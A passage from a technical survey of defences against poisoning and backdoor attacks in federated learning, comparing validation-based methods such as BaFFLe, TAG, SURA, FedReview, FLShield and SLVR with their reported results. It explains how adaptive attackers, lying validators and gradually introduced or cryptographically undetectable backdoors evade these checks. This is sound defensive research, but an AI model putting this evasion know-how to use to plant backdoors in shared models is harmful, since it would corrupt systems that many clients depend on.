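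The validator votes to reject if the new factor is higher than the average factor of the last few accepted models (five when $\ell=20$). Some honest models will exceed this threshold, because it is an average of factors from accepted models. When the server ran the test alone on CIFAR-10 with $\ell=20$, it wrongly rejected between 11% and 19% of honest rounds.

Voting makes such mistakes rarer. If ten validators each wrongly rejected 15% of honest models, independently of one another, five or more would reject an honest model in only about 1% of rounds. In the experiments, the rate with ten voting clients and $q=5$ was higher, between 2% and 3%, probably because validators who test the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A high $q$ reduces false alarms but lets more attacks through, and $q$ also has to exceed the number of validators who might vote dishonestly.

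### How BaFFLe performed

The main experiments started with a model that had reached more than 90% accuracy over 10,000 clean rounds. CIFAR-10 had 100 clients and FEMNIST had 3,550, with moderately uneven mixes of classes. Each experiment lasted 50 rounds, with ten clients training and ten validating in each round. In three of the rounds, one malicious client tried to replace the global model with a backdoored one. Andreina and colleagues ran each experiment five times.

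On CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to label cars with striped backgrounds as birds, and no validator had such pictures. The table shows the results when only clients voted, as ranges over three splits of the data between clients and server.

| Earlier steps compared ($\ell$) | CIFAR-10, attacks missed | CIFAR-10, honest rounds rejected | FEMNIST, attacks missed | FEMNIST, honest rounds rejected |
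|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–10% | 0.7–2.1% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 0% | 2.1–2.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 20–60% | 0–2.1% | 0–10% | 0% |

Andreina and colleagues report as their main result that BaFFLe, with $\ell=20$, detected every attack and rejected fewer than 5% of honest rounds. But they chose 20 after seeing these experiments, and the neighbouring values did much worse. A deployed server would have to choose $\ell$ without knowing which rounds were poisoned. The perfect detection rate also comes from at most 15 attacks per setting.

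With $\ell=10$, BaFFLe's vote accepted every FEMNIST round, whether poisoned or honest. The attack should have been easy to notice, because it made the model mislabel an entire class of characters, and any validator with examples of that class could see the errors directly. FedVal detected the horse-to-deer attack in the same way, using a balanced validation set.

BaFFLe treats previously accepted models as clean, so earlier poisoning could undermine it. Andreina and colleagues also tested this case by switching the defence on at round 530 of a new training run, after the attacker had poisoned rounds 100 and 300. On CIFAR-10, the early backdoors disappeared within a round because the model was still changing fast. BaFFLe then detected all but one of the later attacks across the two datasets.

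BaFFLe tested an adaptive attacker only on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the test and its parameters $\ell$ and $q$, trained its model to make mistakes only on the backdoor images, and submitted updates that passed the test on its own data.

| Attacks missed on CIFAR-10, by share of data held by clients | Clients vote | Server alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
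| Adaptive attack, 90% | 11% | 33% | 0% |
| Ordinary attack, 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive attack, 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary attack, 99% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Adaptive attack, 99% | 0% | 33% | 0% |

All the rates are multiples of one ninth, which suggests nine attacks per setting. So the voting clients seem to have missed one ordinary attack and one adaptive attack, too few to show whether adapting helped. The server alone did worse against the adaptive attacker, missing a third of the attacks in two of the three settings.

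Andreina and colleagues attribute the clients' advantage to the variety of their data. An attacker can check that its model behaves normally on its own examples, but it doesn't know the validators' examples. In the worst cases, though, about half the validators judged an adaptively poisoned model clean, so a few dishonest votes could have changed the result. An attacker with data more like the validators' would also be harder to detect.

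BaFFLe did poorly in a later test on CIFAR-10, reported in *CrowdGuard* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022). The attacker trained the backdoor while keeping the rest of the model's behaviour close to normal, and the backdoor worked on 80% of the chosen inputs. Rieger and colleagues gave BaFFLe 30 clean rounds to build its history, starting at round 100, when the model was much less mature than in the original experiments. Andreina and colleagues had warned that per-class errors still vary a lot at that stage, so the result may be weaker evidence of how BaFFLe performs later in training.

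Rieger and colleagues blame BaFFLe's use of only the model's final answers, which an attacker tries hardest to keep normal. Their own defence also has clients test models on their private data, but it compares the outputs of the network's hidden layers as well. They argue that an attacker can't make all of these outputs look normal without weakening the backdoor. In the same test, their defence correctly identified every poisoned and honest model.

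### Rejecting a round or rejecting a client

BaFFLe accepts or rejects a whole round without identifying which client sent a poisoned update, so it doesn't produce a whitelist of clients. When the server rejects a round, it also discards the honest clients' work, and the malicious client can take part again the next time the server selects it. A rule such as LFR can drop the suspicious update and keep the others.

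How much discarding rounds slows training depends on how often the server selects attackers. Suppose it draws ten of 100 clients per round, every malicious client attacks whenever it is selected, and BaFFLe detects every attack. With one malicious client, the server discards 10% of rounds. With five it discards 42%, with ten 67% and with 20 about 90%. Attackers could therefore bring training close to a halt even if they failed to plant a backdoor. With the 3,550 clients in the FEMNIST experiments, random selection would include a single attacker once in 355 rounds on average, and losing that round would hardly matter.

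BaFFLe judges the whole round, so the server needs only the combined model. This helps privacy because BaFFLe, unlike LFR, Zeno and FedVal, works with secure aggregation. In principle, a server could use BaFFLe to detect an attack and identify the attacker by other means, but under secure aggregation it would first need a way to examine individual updates.

Sending the history of models also takes up bandwidth. Twenty models of 10 megabytes each add up to 200 megabytes per selected client, which Andreina and colleagues estimate compression would reduce to about 20 megabytes. That load is acceptable for hospitals or banks but could be a burden on phones.

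### TAG: estimating how far an honest client would change the outputs

*Trusted Aggregation (TAG)* evaluates clients one by one. Lavond, Cheng and Li (2024) noticed that backdoored models give unusual logits (the raw class scores that a model converts into probabilities) on clean inputs, especially for the class the attacker wants the model to predict.

The server keeps a small clean dataset and acts as an additional, trusted client. In each round it trains its own copy of the global model on this data. It uses the copy only to estimate how much honest training changes the outputs, and leaves it out of the average.

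The server then runs the old global model, its own copy and every client's model on the clean data. For each class, it compares the distribution of the logits from each newly trained model with the distribution from the global model. Let $F_c^{(j)}(t)$ be the share of examples to which client $j$'s model gives a logit of at most $t$ for class $c$, and let $F_c^{(G)}(t)$ be the same share for the global model. The distance between them is

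$$v_c^{(j)} = \max_t \left|F_c^{(j)}(t) - F_c^{(G)}(t)\right|.$$

This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The server computes the same distance $v_c^{(T)}$ for its own copy. It admits client $j$ if

$$\max_c v_c^{(j)} < \theta \, \max_c v_c^{(T)},$$

where $\theta$ is at least 1 and allows for honest clients that change the model more than the server does.

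For example, suppose the clean dataset has five images and the global model gives them the logits 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the class "bird".

- The server's copy gives 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The largest gap between the two distributions is 0.2. With $\theta=2$, the threshold is 0.4 if no other class moved further.
- An honest client's model gives 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Its distance is also 0.2, and the server admits it.
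- A malicious client's model gives 3.5, 4.5, 5.5, 6.5 and 7.5. Three of the global model's five logits are below all of these, so the distance is 0.6 and the server excludes the client.

The malicious model may still label all five images correctly, as long as the right class has the highest logit for each image. An accuracy test would then not detect that the model is malicious.

The distance also ignores which image received which logit. If a model swapped the logits of the first and last images, the distance would be zero, although both predictions might now be wrong. TAG can thus detect a change that leaves accuracy intact and miss one that reduces it, so combining it with a test of loss or error makes sense. Lavond and colleagues suggest combining TAG with other filters, but for the general reason that different defences can catch different attacks.

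### TAG's threshold and results

Lavond and colleagues give a partial argument for choosing $\theta$. If honest clients' distances for each class are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, then that maximum is between one and two times the average of a client's highest distance. They concede that this assumption may be unrealistic. In practice they set $\theta$ to 2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and to 1.1 for STL10, another set of photographs in ten classes.

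The threshold can be unstable because it depends on a single training run by the server. A malicious client could pass in a round where the server's copy happened to change a lot, so Lavond and colleagues smooth the threshold. Without smoothing, a threshold with $\theta=2$ would also exclude nobody whenever the server's own model moved by more than 0.5 on any class, because the distance can't exceed 1.

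The attack conditions were severe, with the same malicious clients taking part in every round from the start and sending 10%, 20% or 40% of the updates. They used two existing backdoor attacks. One splits the trigger among several clients, and the other, Neurotoxin, is designed to make the backdoor last longer by changing parameters that honest clients rarely update. TAG stopped the backdoor on all three datasets at every share of attackers, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. The median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, which like TAG uses clean server data, failed in every case, though FLTrust sometimes delayed the backdoor.

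In most of these tests, the clients had nearly the same mix of classes. Lavond and colleagues report that TAG also worked with moderately imbalanced data and wasn't sensitive to the size or class mix of the server's dataset. More extreme imbalance could still cause false rejections. An honest client with only cat and dog pictures may push the logits of the other eight classes lower than training on a balanced dataset would, and TAG would treat this as a sign of a backdoor.

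Neither attack was designed to pass TAG. Since the test measures only how far the logits on clean inputs move, a malicious client could train its model to limit that movement, using images similar to the server's. The experiments don't show how much of the backdoor would survive this training. Lavond and colleagues note that quite different models can give similar outputs, and that a defence that compares gradients might do better in that case.

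### When clean predictions reveal nothing

Both defences work only if a backdoor visibly affects clean predictions. BaFFLe can detect a backdoor if the errors for some class change abruptly from one round to the next. An attacker might avoid this by introducing the backdoor gradually, because each accepted model becomes part of the history that validators use to judge the next one. TAG compares each client with a newly trained model, so it doesn't depend on a history of predictions in the same way, but it can detect a backdoor only if the backdoor changes the logits more than honest training does.

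Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an untrusted company paid to train a customer's model can plant a backdoor that efficient tests of the model's answers can't detect. No such test finds even one input where the model's answer differs from that of the same model without the backdoor. For some simple kinds of model, the backdoor stays undetectable even if the customer can inspect all the parameters and the training data.

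In that setting, the attacker controls the entire training process. A malicious client in federated learning controls only its own update, which the server averages with others, so the theorem doesn't prove that such a client could plant an undetectable backdoor. It does mean that testing predictions on clean data can't provide a general guarantee against backdoors. Later work has extended the construction from simplified networks to modern image classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports one test in which a backdoored blood-cell classifier reached 97% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 98% for a clean one, and gave the attacker's label to 90% of images containing the trigger.

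*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples, a defender can reconstruct the rule that triggers it by repeating the attacker's training procedure. But the defender needs as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. A server with only clean validation data has no triggered examples, so this result doesn't help BaFFLe or TAG.

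### Current backdoors and newer tests

Recent experiments suggest that a test of validation loss can stop some backdoors but not the strongest current ones. In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) tested defences in decentralised federated learning, where clients exchange models directly, without a server. One defence, UBAR, accepts or rejects other clients' models using a test based on the models' loss. Of the 20 clients, 15% were malicious. The table gives the share of triggered images to which the worst-affected honest client's model assigned the attacker's label. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic signs.

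| Attack success under UBAR (%), Bouchiha and colleagues | CIFAR-10, IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID | GTSRB, IID | GTSRB, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurotoxin | 12.8 | 22.6 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| A3FL | 79.9 | 81.9 | 4.8 | 26.1 |
| IBA | 72.3 | 80.7 | 4.6 | 40.2 |

UBAR mostly stopped Neurotoxin, one of the two attacks in TAG's experiments. A3FL and IBA, both from 2023, optimise their triggers instead of using a fixed pattern, and they usually succeeded against UBAR on CIFAR-10. UBAR did much better on traffic signs, so success on one dataset is weak evidence of success on another. UBAR also reduced accuracy when clients' data differed. On non-IID traffic signs, the lowest accuracy among honest clients was between 80% and 83% with UBAR, but above 90% with most other defences.

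These results show that Neurotoxin, an attack TAG did well against, is a comparatively weak test today. They don't measure BaFFLe or TAG directly, since a client in a decentralised network sees only its neighbours' models, and UBAR doesn't use BaFFLe's per-class errors or TAG's logits.

A newer approach also uses clean examples. The server deliberately makes a copy of each model worse at them, which is called unlearning, and observes how the copy responds. *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (2024) introduced a defence of this kind, MASA, based on the observation that malicious parameters are less active on the main task. Two models with equal accuracy on clean data may therefore respond differently to unlearning.

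MASA needs a fairly large clean dataset. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, reduced this to ten images with a method called SURA:

1. For each client, the server builds a test model from 90% of the client's update and 10% of the average update. This makes honest clients with different data easier to compare.
2. It takes 12 training steps in the wrong direction, so that the loss on the ten images rises.
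3. It resets the running averages that some networks keep of their internal signals, which the 12 steps have also changed, and measures how far the loss rose.
4. It rejects clients whose loss rose unusually far. The limit is about three median absolute deviations above the median client.

In a separate comparison on CIFAR-100, the third step, resetting the averages, reduced the mean success rate of the attacks from 29% to 0.8%. The method probably fails if most clients are malicious, because the server compares each client with the median.

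In the main experiments on CIFAR-100, four of 20 clients were malicious and data differed strongly between clients. Without a defence, six backdoor attacks succeeded on 99.3% of triggered images on average. SURA reduced this to 0.5% and wrongly rejected 1.65% of honest clients. Accuracy on images without triggers was 52.4% with SURA and 53.3% without a defence.

| Mean attack success (%), Kim and colleagues | Clean images | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
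|---|---|---|---|
| MASA | 10 | 80.14 | 79.55 |
| MASA | 500 | 0.35 | 48.65 |
| SURA | 10 | 0.53 | 26.13 |

On CIFAR-10, the model trained under SURA still gave a quarter of triggered images the attacker's label. Kim and colleagues used a different network for CIFAR-10 but kept the settings they had chosen for CIFAR-100, so new settings might improve the result. But a server that doesn't know about the attack can't easily tell whether its settings need changing, because ordinary accuracy was about 88% under all three defences in the table.

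Kim and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the defence. Without the server's ten test images, these attackers succeeded on less than 0.4% of triggered images. When they had the exact test images and could adjust both the direction and the size of their updates, they succeeded on 94.9%. Unlike Zeno, SURA uses the same test examples throughout training, so a single leak would compromise every later round.

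## Using clients' private data for validation: FLShield and SLVR

Most of the tests described so far need clean, labelled data at the server, but a server often has none that represents its clients. As Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) point out in *PoCQ*, the records that would make a good validation set for a federation of hospitals can't leave those hospitals. Even a representative set from elsewhere goes out of date as hospitals join or their patients change. The clients already hold suitable, current data, so several designs use it for testing.

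As in BaFFLe, the variety of the clients' data makes attacks harder to hide. But the server can't check a client's test results because it never sees the data used to produce them. A malicious validator can therefore report that a poisoned model works well or that an honest client's model is useless.

Testing also exposes one client's update to other clients. Gradient inversion, which searches for training examples that would have produced a given update, can sometimes recover private images from it. In BaFFLe, clients avoid this exposure by testing only the combined model, but a single attacker can then cause the whole round of updates to be discarded.

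### Cross-validation, DTrust and FedReview

In *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2019), the server averages the updates within random groups and sends each average to a few clients outside the group. These clients answer only yes or no to whether the model classifies each class acceptably, so a dishonest client can't submit an arbitrarily high score. With three validators, one complaint halves the group's weight and two reduce it to zero. The server also adds noise to the averages to hide which clients took part.

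Zhao and colleagues put the chance that a poisoned average goes to three malicious validators at 0.03% when ten of 100 clients are malicious. But if two of the three validators are malicious, the group still keeps half its weight, because only the one honest validator reports the poisoning. With groups of ten, this happens to about 2.5% of the groups that contain one poisoned update. The damage is limited, since halving the weight cut the backdoor's success rate to about 15% in their tests.

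DTrust, part of the malware-detection system in *CELEST* (Ongun, Boboila and colleagues, 2022), lets the server check a client's complaint about the global model. Each client is an organisation that keeps a small "trust dataset" of labelled web traffic and tests every new global model on it. If the loss rises too far above its previous minimum, the client sends this dataset to the server. The server confirms the malicious samples with public threat-intelligence services such as VirusTotal. It then recombines the last round's updates, leaving out one client at a time, as LFR does, and removes any client whose update raised the loss by more than a set amount.

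Ongun and colleagues tested DTrust with 30 clients, of which five were malicious and five others had seen the malware before. The attack lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, from 0.93 to 0.11, and DTrust restored it to 0.93. Few other fields have public services that can confirm a label, and a client that complains has to reveal some of its private data.

In *FedReview*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) replaced this outside confirmation with a vote:

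1. The server sends the round's updates to randomly chosen reviewers, none of whom trained in that round.
2. Each reviewer ranks the updates by their loss on its own data. It also counts the updates whose loss exceeds the median by more than one median absolute deviation.
3. The server takes the median of these counts as its estimate $n$ of the number of poisoned updates.
4. Each reviewer's $n$ worst-ranked updates get a vote against them, and the server drops the $n$ updates with the most votes.

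With 20% of clients malicious, FedReview reached 84.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack that reduced plain averaging to 10%. Without an attack, both reached 87.8%. If honest losses are spread symmetrically around their median, about a quarter of them exceed the counting rule's limit, so the server would drop two or three of ten updates even when nobody attacks. Reviewers receive each update unaltered, which leaves it open to gradient inversion.

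### How many lying validators a vote can survive

Suppose 12 reviewers vote on which of two updates to drop. One update is poisoned, and the other comes from an honest client with unusual data. Dishonest reviewers always vote to drop the honest client's update. The table compares a case where all honest reviewers recognise the poisoned update with one where two of them mistake the honest client's update for the poisoned one.

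| Liars among 12 reviewers | Votes (poisoned : honest), no mistakes | Votes (poisoned : honest), two mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 : 3 | 7 : 5 |
| 4 | 8 : 4 | 6 : 6 |
| 5 | 7 : 5 | 5 : 7 |
| 6 | 6 : 6 | 4 : 8 |
| 7 | 5 : 7 | 3 : 9 |

If honest reviewers make no mistakes, the vote fails once half of the reviewers lie. If two honest reviewers are mistaken, it fails once a third lie. In general, if a share $q$ of reviewers lie and a share $a$ of the honest ones are mistaken, the server drops the poisoned update only if $(1-q)(1-a) > \frac12$. Non-IID data lead to more honest mistakes, so the vote can withstand fewer liars. FedReview asks reviewers to use class-balanced samples for this reason, but a client can't do so if it has no data for some classes.

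Selecting reviewers at random adds some risk. Zheng and colleagues calculate that with 20% malicious clients and at least ten reviewers, honest reviewers make up at least half of the panel over 99% of the time, counting ties. With ten reviewers drawn from 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, malicious clients fill at least half of the seats in about 2.5% of rounds. If they fill more than half, they can also push the median count to zero, and the server then drops nobody.

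Having every client vote means the result doesn't depend on which clients are randomly chosen, but it requires far more testing. In *FIDELIS* (2025), every client votes using a model that evaluates how each update behaves on test data. An update is accepted if more than half of the clients approve it. The method assumes that malicious clients are not a majority.

Another approach makes dishonest votes detectable. Abed and colleagues observe that when validators use private data, nobody else can recompute their votes, so nobody can prove that a vote was dishonest. In PoCQ, validators instead publish the measurements behind each vote, which are the lengths of an update's layers and its direction relative to other updates. Other clients can check these figures, but PoCQ does not test predictions at all.

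*ZK-HybridFL* (2026) uses cryptographic proofs to stop clients from reporting a false loss or accuracy, and it requires more than two-thirds of its checking committee to be honest. But proving that a calculation is correct doesn't show that the examples were labelled correctly.

### FLShield: testing blends of updates

Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, addressed both dishonest reports and exposed updates. Clients in FLShield test "representative models", each of which combines several clients' updates. A round works as follows:

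1. For each client, the server builds a representative model from the global model $G$, the client's update $u_i$ and an average $\bar u_i$ of the other updates:

$$E_i = G + 0.25\,u_i + 0.75\,\bar u_i.$$

The average gives more weight to updates that point in a similar direction to $u_i$ and zero weight to those that point the opposite way.

2. Randomly chosen clients test these models on their own data and report a score for every class.
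3. The server compares the validators' reports and discards the outliers.
4. It averages the remaining reports, takes each model's score on its worst class, and keeps the better half of the models.
5. It goes back to the individual updates behind those models, shortens any that are too long and averages them.

In a second version for larger federations, the server clusters the updates and tests the average of each cluster. This requires fewer tests, but an honest client may share a cluster with an attacker.

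The reported score is the loss impact per class. For validator $v$ with examples $D_{v,c}$ of class $c$, it is

$$\ell_c(E,v) = \frac{1}{|D_{v,c}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{v,c}} \bigl[L(G,x,y) - L(E,x,y)\bigr],$$

where $L$ is the cross-entropy. A positive score means that the representative model predicts the class better than the current global model. Validators use between 10 and 30 examples per class. They leave a class blank if they have fewer than ten, and the server estimates the missing value from the other reports.

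Like FedVal's class scores, separate scores stop a validator's most common class from dominating its report. They can also reveal damage to one class that an average would hide, as in BaFFLe. When Kabir and colleagues ranked models by their worst class, the final model recognised 83.6% of the targeted class on CIFAR-10, compared with 73.0% when they ranked models by their average.

Measuring accuracy per class instead of loss worked much worse. It let through 26% of malicious representative models, while measuring loss let through none. Blending updates helped detection as well as privacy. The defence failed when validators tested single updates, probably because a model trained on one client's data generalises poorly even if the client is honest.

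### Results against poisoning and lying validators

Kabir and colleagues ran their tests on Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and a set of consumer loan records divided among 51 clients by US state. In most tests, 40% of clients were malicious. The next table shows what happened when the malicious clients relabelled one class as another, for example cars as trucks. The bottom row shows an ideal defence that removes every malicious update and no others.

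| Targeted class recognised (%), Kabir and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36.9 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 47.6 |
| FLTrust | 59.7 | 98.7 | 57.2 | 89.1 |
| FLShield, one blend per client | 81.0 | 99.1 | 83.6 | 97.7 |
| FLShield, clusters | 84.0 | 99.3 | 81.1 | 97.4 |
| Ideal defence | 82.0 | 99.3 | 83.6 | 95.9 |

FLShield sometimes beat the ideal defence. Kabir and colleagues attribute this to FLShield also dropping honest updates that generalise poorly. Its advantage over other defences was against targeted attacks. Against an untargeted attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 80.8%, close to 80.1% for FLTrust and 80.4% for a variant of the geometric median.

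FLShield also stopped a backdoor whose trigger the attackers had split among several clients. The backdoor worked on less than 2% of triggered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 66% without a defence. On the loan data, the version with one blend per client did worse against this attack, but the clustering version still matched the ideal defence.

Validation on clean examples can reveal a backdoor because backdoor training examples replace ordinary ones, so the malicious update lowers the loss on clean examples less than an honest update does. An update trained on few enough backdoor examples passes the check, but with four per batch of 64, the backdoor worked on only 3.3% of its targets even without a defence. Attackers who optimise their triggers, as in A3FL and IBA, may get a better trade-off between passing the check and making the backdoor work, but the experiments did not include these attacks.

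For the non-IID tests, Kabir and colleagues gave each client half of its examples from a single class, or drew uneven mixes from a Dirichlet distribution. FLShield still performed about as well as the ideal defence against relabelling on Fashion-MNIST. Reports from validators with the same main class differed by 0.0126 on average, and reports from validators with different main classes differed by 0.0128. Both tests varied only the proportions of the classes, and scoring by class removes the effect of those proportions. A hospital whose scanner produces different images of the same disease from those at other hospitals would be a harder case.

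In two further attacks, malicious validators who knew the defence and had an estimate of the honest reports submitted false scores. In one, they optimised the false reports to raise the malicious models' ranking while staying close to the honest reports. In the other, they started from the true scores and changed them as little as possible. On CIFAR-10, FLShield rejected every malicious update in seven of the eight combinations of lying strategy, poisoning attack and FLShield version. In the eighth, it caught 90% of them, and the backdoor worked on only 2.5% of triggered images. Without the outlier filter, FLShield caught 10% of malicious updates under one of these attacks, and the final model recognised 15.7% of images in the targeted class.

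The filter relies on honest reports being similar to one another and outnumbering false ones. Even when the filter works, the defence inevitably rejects some honest updates because it keeps only half of the models. The version with one blend per client rejected about 13% of honest updates when 40% of clients were malicious, and it would reject half in a round without attackers.

To check privacy, Kabir and colleagues tried to reconstruct 50 CIFAR-10 images by gradient inversion. They scored each reconstruction on its perceptual difference from the original, so a lower score means a closer match. The closest reconstruction from a single client's update scored 0.09 when the attacker had extra information about the labels and the network's internal statistics. The closest from a cluster average scored 0.48, and the images were unrecognisable. The test covered only one attack, published in 2020,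 so it does not guarantee that averaging hides the data.

### SLVR: computing with data that nobody can read

FLShield's server can normally read every update, although Kabir and colleagues describe an extension that splits updates between two servers. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) builds this kind of protection into the whole test. It uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers calculate a result from data that none of them can read.

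Suppose an update contains the number 7. The client splits it into three shares, 41, 88 and 78, which add up to 207, or 7 if only the last two digits count. It sends one share to each of three computers, and each share on its own looks like a random number. Another client splits 5 into 63, 20 and 22 in the same way. Each computer adds the two shares it holds, giving 104, 108 and 100. These add up to 312, and the last two digits are 12, the sum of 7 and 5, although no computer received either number.

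Multiplying or comparing hidden numbers requires the computers to exchange messages. With these operations, they can run a hidden model on hidden examples and count its correct answers. A round of SLVR has six steps:

1. Each client sends shares of its update, and of a random sample of its training data, to the computing nodes.
2. For each update, the nodes randomly choose a committee of $2m_c+1$ clients, where $m_c$ is the number of malicious clients.
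3. On each committee member's data, the nodes calculate how much more accurate the client's new model is than the current global model.
4. They drop the $m_c/2$ highest and the $m_c/2$ lowest differences and average the rest to get the update's score.
5. They also measure the length of each update and fail any that exceeds a set multiple of the median length.
6. They select the best-scoring updates, leaving out as many as there are malicious clients. They multiply each update by a hidden 1 if it passed both checks and by a hidden 0 otherwise, add up the results and reveal only the total.

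The server therefore knows that every update in the total passed the accuracy check, without seeing the updates, the validation data or the list of clients that passed. Committee members don't report scores themselves, so a malicious member can cheat only by supplying misleading data.

The privacy guarantee requires that fewer than half of the computing nodes are corrupt, so at most one if there are three. Corrupt nodes may collude with malicious clients. The nodes can be separate servers or a group of clients. SLVR supports protocols for nodes that follow the rules but try to read the data, and for nodes that cheat. With cheating nodes, the protocol guarantees a correct total if it runs to the end, but it doesn't guarantee that it will finish, so a corrupt node can still interrupt training. Choi and colleagues don't try to prevent people from inferring private information from the finished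 global model.

### Misleading data in a committee

Each committee has an honest majority by design, but that doesn't always protect the score from manipulation. With ten malicious clients, a committee has 21 members, and the nodes drop five scores at each end. Suppose a poisoned update lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on every honest member's data, while an honest update raises it by 2 points. The malicious members supply data that produce the most extreme scores possible, $+1$ for the poisoned update and $-1$ for the honest one.

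- With five malicious members, the trimming removes all their scores. The poisoned update gets $-0.10$ and the honest one $+0.02$.
- With six, one false score survives among the 11 that the nodes average. The poisoned update gets $(1 - 10\times0.10)/11 = 0$, and the honest one gets $(-1 + 10\times0.02)/11 \approx -0.07$.

The poisoned update now ranks higher, although only 29% of the members are malicious. A majority vote could have withstood ten malicious members out of 21 if the honest members agreed. SLVR is more sensitive because it averages scores, so one extreme score can outweigh several moderate ones.

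Random selection makes such committees rare when few clients are malicious. If ten of 100 clients are malicious, about 0.5% of committees contain six or more of them. If 20 of 100 are malicious, committees have 41 members and the nodes drop the ten highest and ten lowest scores, but about 12% of committees contain more than ten malicious members.

### SLVR's results under adaptive attack

Choi and colleagues tested SLVR with 100 clients that had moderately uneven mixes of classes. The attackers knew the defence and could directly set the scores from their own data to $+1$ or $-1$, which is at least as powerful as supplying any real dataset. The table gives accuracy after 500 rounds with 10% malicious clients. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

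| Accuracy (%) under adaptive attack, Choi and colleagues | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit from clients' median | 88.3 | 70.9 | 19.8 | 21.8 |
| Length limit from public data | 45.4 | 58.3 | 18.9 | 12.2 |
| Distance from an update on public data | 96.5 | 79.8 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| Direction of the update | 86.3 | 71.4 | 43.1 | 22.1 |
| SLVR | 97.4 | 83.0 | 83.6 | 73.3 |

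The reported gain of up to 50% is in percentage points and comes from CIFAR-10, where SLVR led the best alternative by 44 points. Its lead was only 3 points on Fashion-MNIST and 1 on MNIST. When attackers added noise, flipped labels or reversed their updates, SLVR had no clear advantage on any dataset. With 20% malicious clients, it still reached 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 1,000 rounds of the adaptive attack.

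None of the alternatives in the table tests predictions, so the comparison shows that an accuracy test can be much stronger than a limit on an update's length or direction. It doesn't show how much SLVR gained from using clients' data. Running the same accuracy test on the server's 10,000 public examples would have shown that.

The attack may also have been too cautious. The attackers submitted a poisoned model only if its accuracy on their own data placed it in the top half of the honest models, although the server accepted the top 90%. They could probably have done more damage by aiming just above the cutoff, especially with the help of false scores.

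A second version of SLVR scores the model's confidence, measured as its highest predicted probability for each example. It reached 73.5% on CIFAR-10 and roughly halves the overhead of the check, but it ignores the labels, so a model that is confidently wrong would get a high score.

### Changing data

SLVR can adapt to changes in clients' data because clients can supply new validation examples in each round. Choi and colleagues tested this with 100 clients that initially had MNIST digits. At regular intervals, either 20 of them switched to house numbers from SVHN, or 20 new clients with house numbers joined. The rules that used a fixed MNIST validation set to limit an update's length or distance rejected every update from clients with house numbers, because these updates were much larger. The limit based on the median length of clients' updates had the same problem. SLVR accepted enough of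 the new updates for the global model to learn both kinds of digit.

For this test, however, Choi and colleagues switched off SLVR's own length check, which also uses the clients' median. They describe that check as most useful early in training, when accuracy scores are less stable. The version that withstood the attacks included the check, so the two tests don't show that one configuration can both adapt to new data and withstand attacks.

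### The cost of secrecy

Choi and colleagues measured running time on a laptop simulating three nodes, with ten validation examples per client. They used the weaker protection, which assumes that nodes follow the rules. The table shows how many seconds the accuracy check took. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 parameters and ResNet-18 about 11 million.

| Accuracy check (seconds), Choi and colleagues | Fast local network | Slower wide-area network |
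|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 10 clients | 13 | 110 |
| LeNet-5, 20 clients | 20 | 175 |
| ResNet-18, 10 clients | 262 | 2,085 |
| ResNet-18, 20 clients | 429 | 3,471 |

These times appear to cover checking a single update. The benchmark used $2m_c+1$ pairs of model and dataset, which is one committee, and the times grow roughly in proportion to the committee's size, from three members to five. If so, checking all 20 ResNet-18 updates one after another would take about 2.4 hours per round on the fast network and 19 hours on the slower one. Choi and colleagues note that the checks can run in parallel on more powerful hardware, but acknowledge that larger federations and models remain computationally demanding.

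SLVR also needs several computing nodes that aren't all controlled by the same attacker. *Armadillo* (2025) avoids this requirement. Its clients send encrypted updates to one server, with proofs that their inputs are valid, and the protocol takes three rounds of communication regardless of the number of clients. Such proofs suit checks that a client can run on its own update, but SLVR's accuracy check combines one client's update with other clients' data.

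Keeping the result of each check secret also prevents the server from learning which clients to exclude permanently. BaFFLe has the same limitation, and Ongun and colleagues note that secure aggregation would limit DTrust in the same way.

*FedGT* (2023) recovers some of this information by testing overlapping groups of clients. Secure aggregation reveals only each group's combined model to the server. Suppose nine clients form a three-by-three grid, and the server tests each row and column as a group. If only the second row and third column fail, the server suspects the client where they cross. If two malicious clients are in different rows and columns, two rows and two columns fail, which leaves four suspects. The server then needs more groups or has to risk excluding honest clients. It also needs a way to test the combined models, and if that test uses predictions, the server again has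 to find suitable validation data.

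## Judging clients by their history instead of clean data: FLDetector and SafeFL

A server without suitable validation data still has a record of the global models it sent out and the updates clients returned. It may also request each client's training loss. Because the record covers many rounds, the server can use it to judge a client's behaviour over time, which a standing whitelist requires.

### FLDetector: forecasting a client's next update

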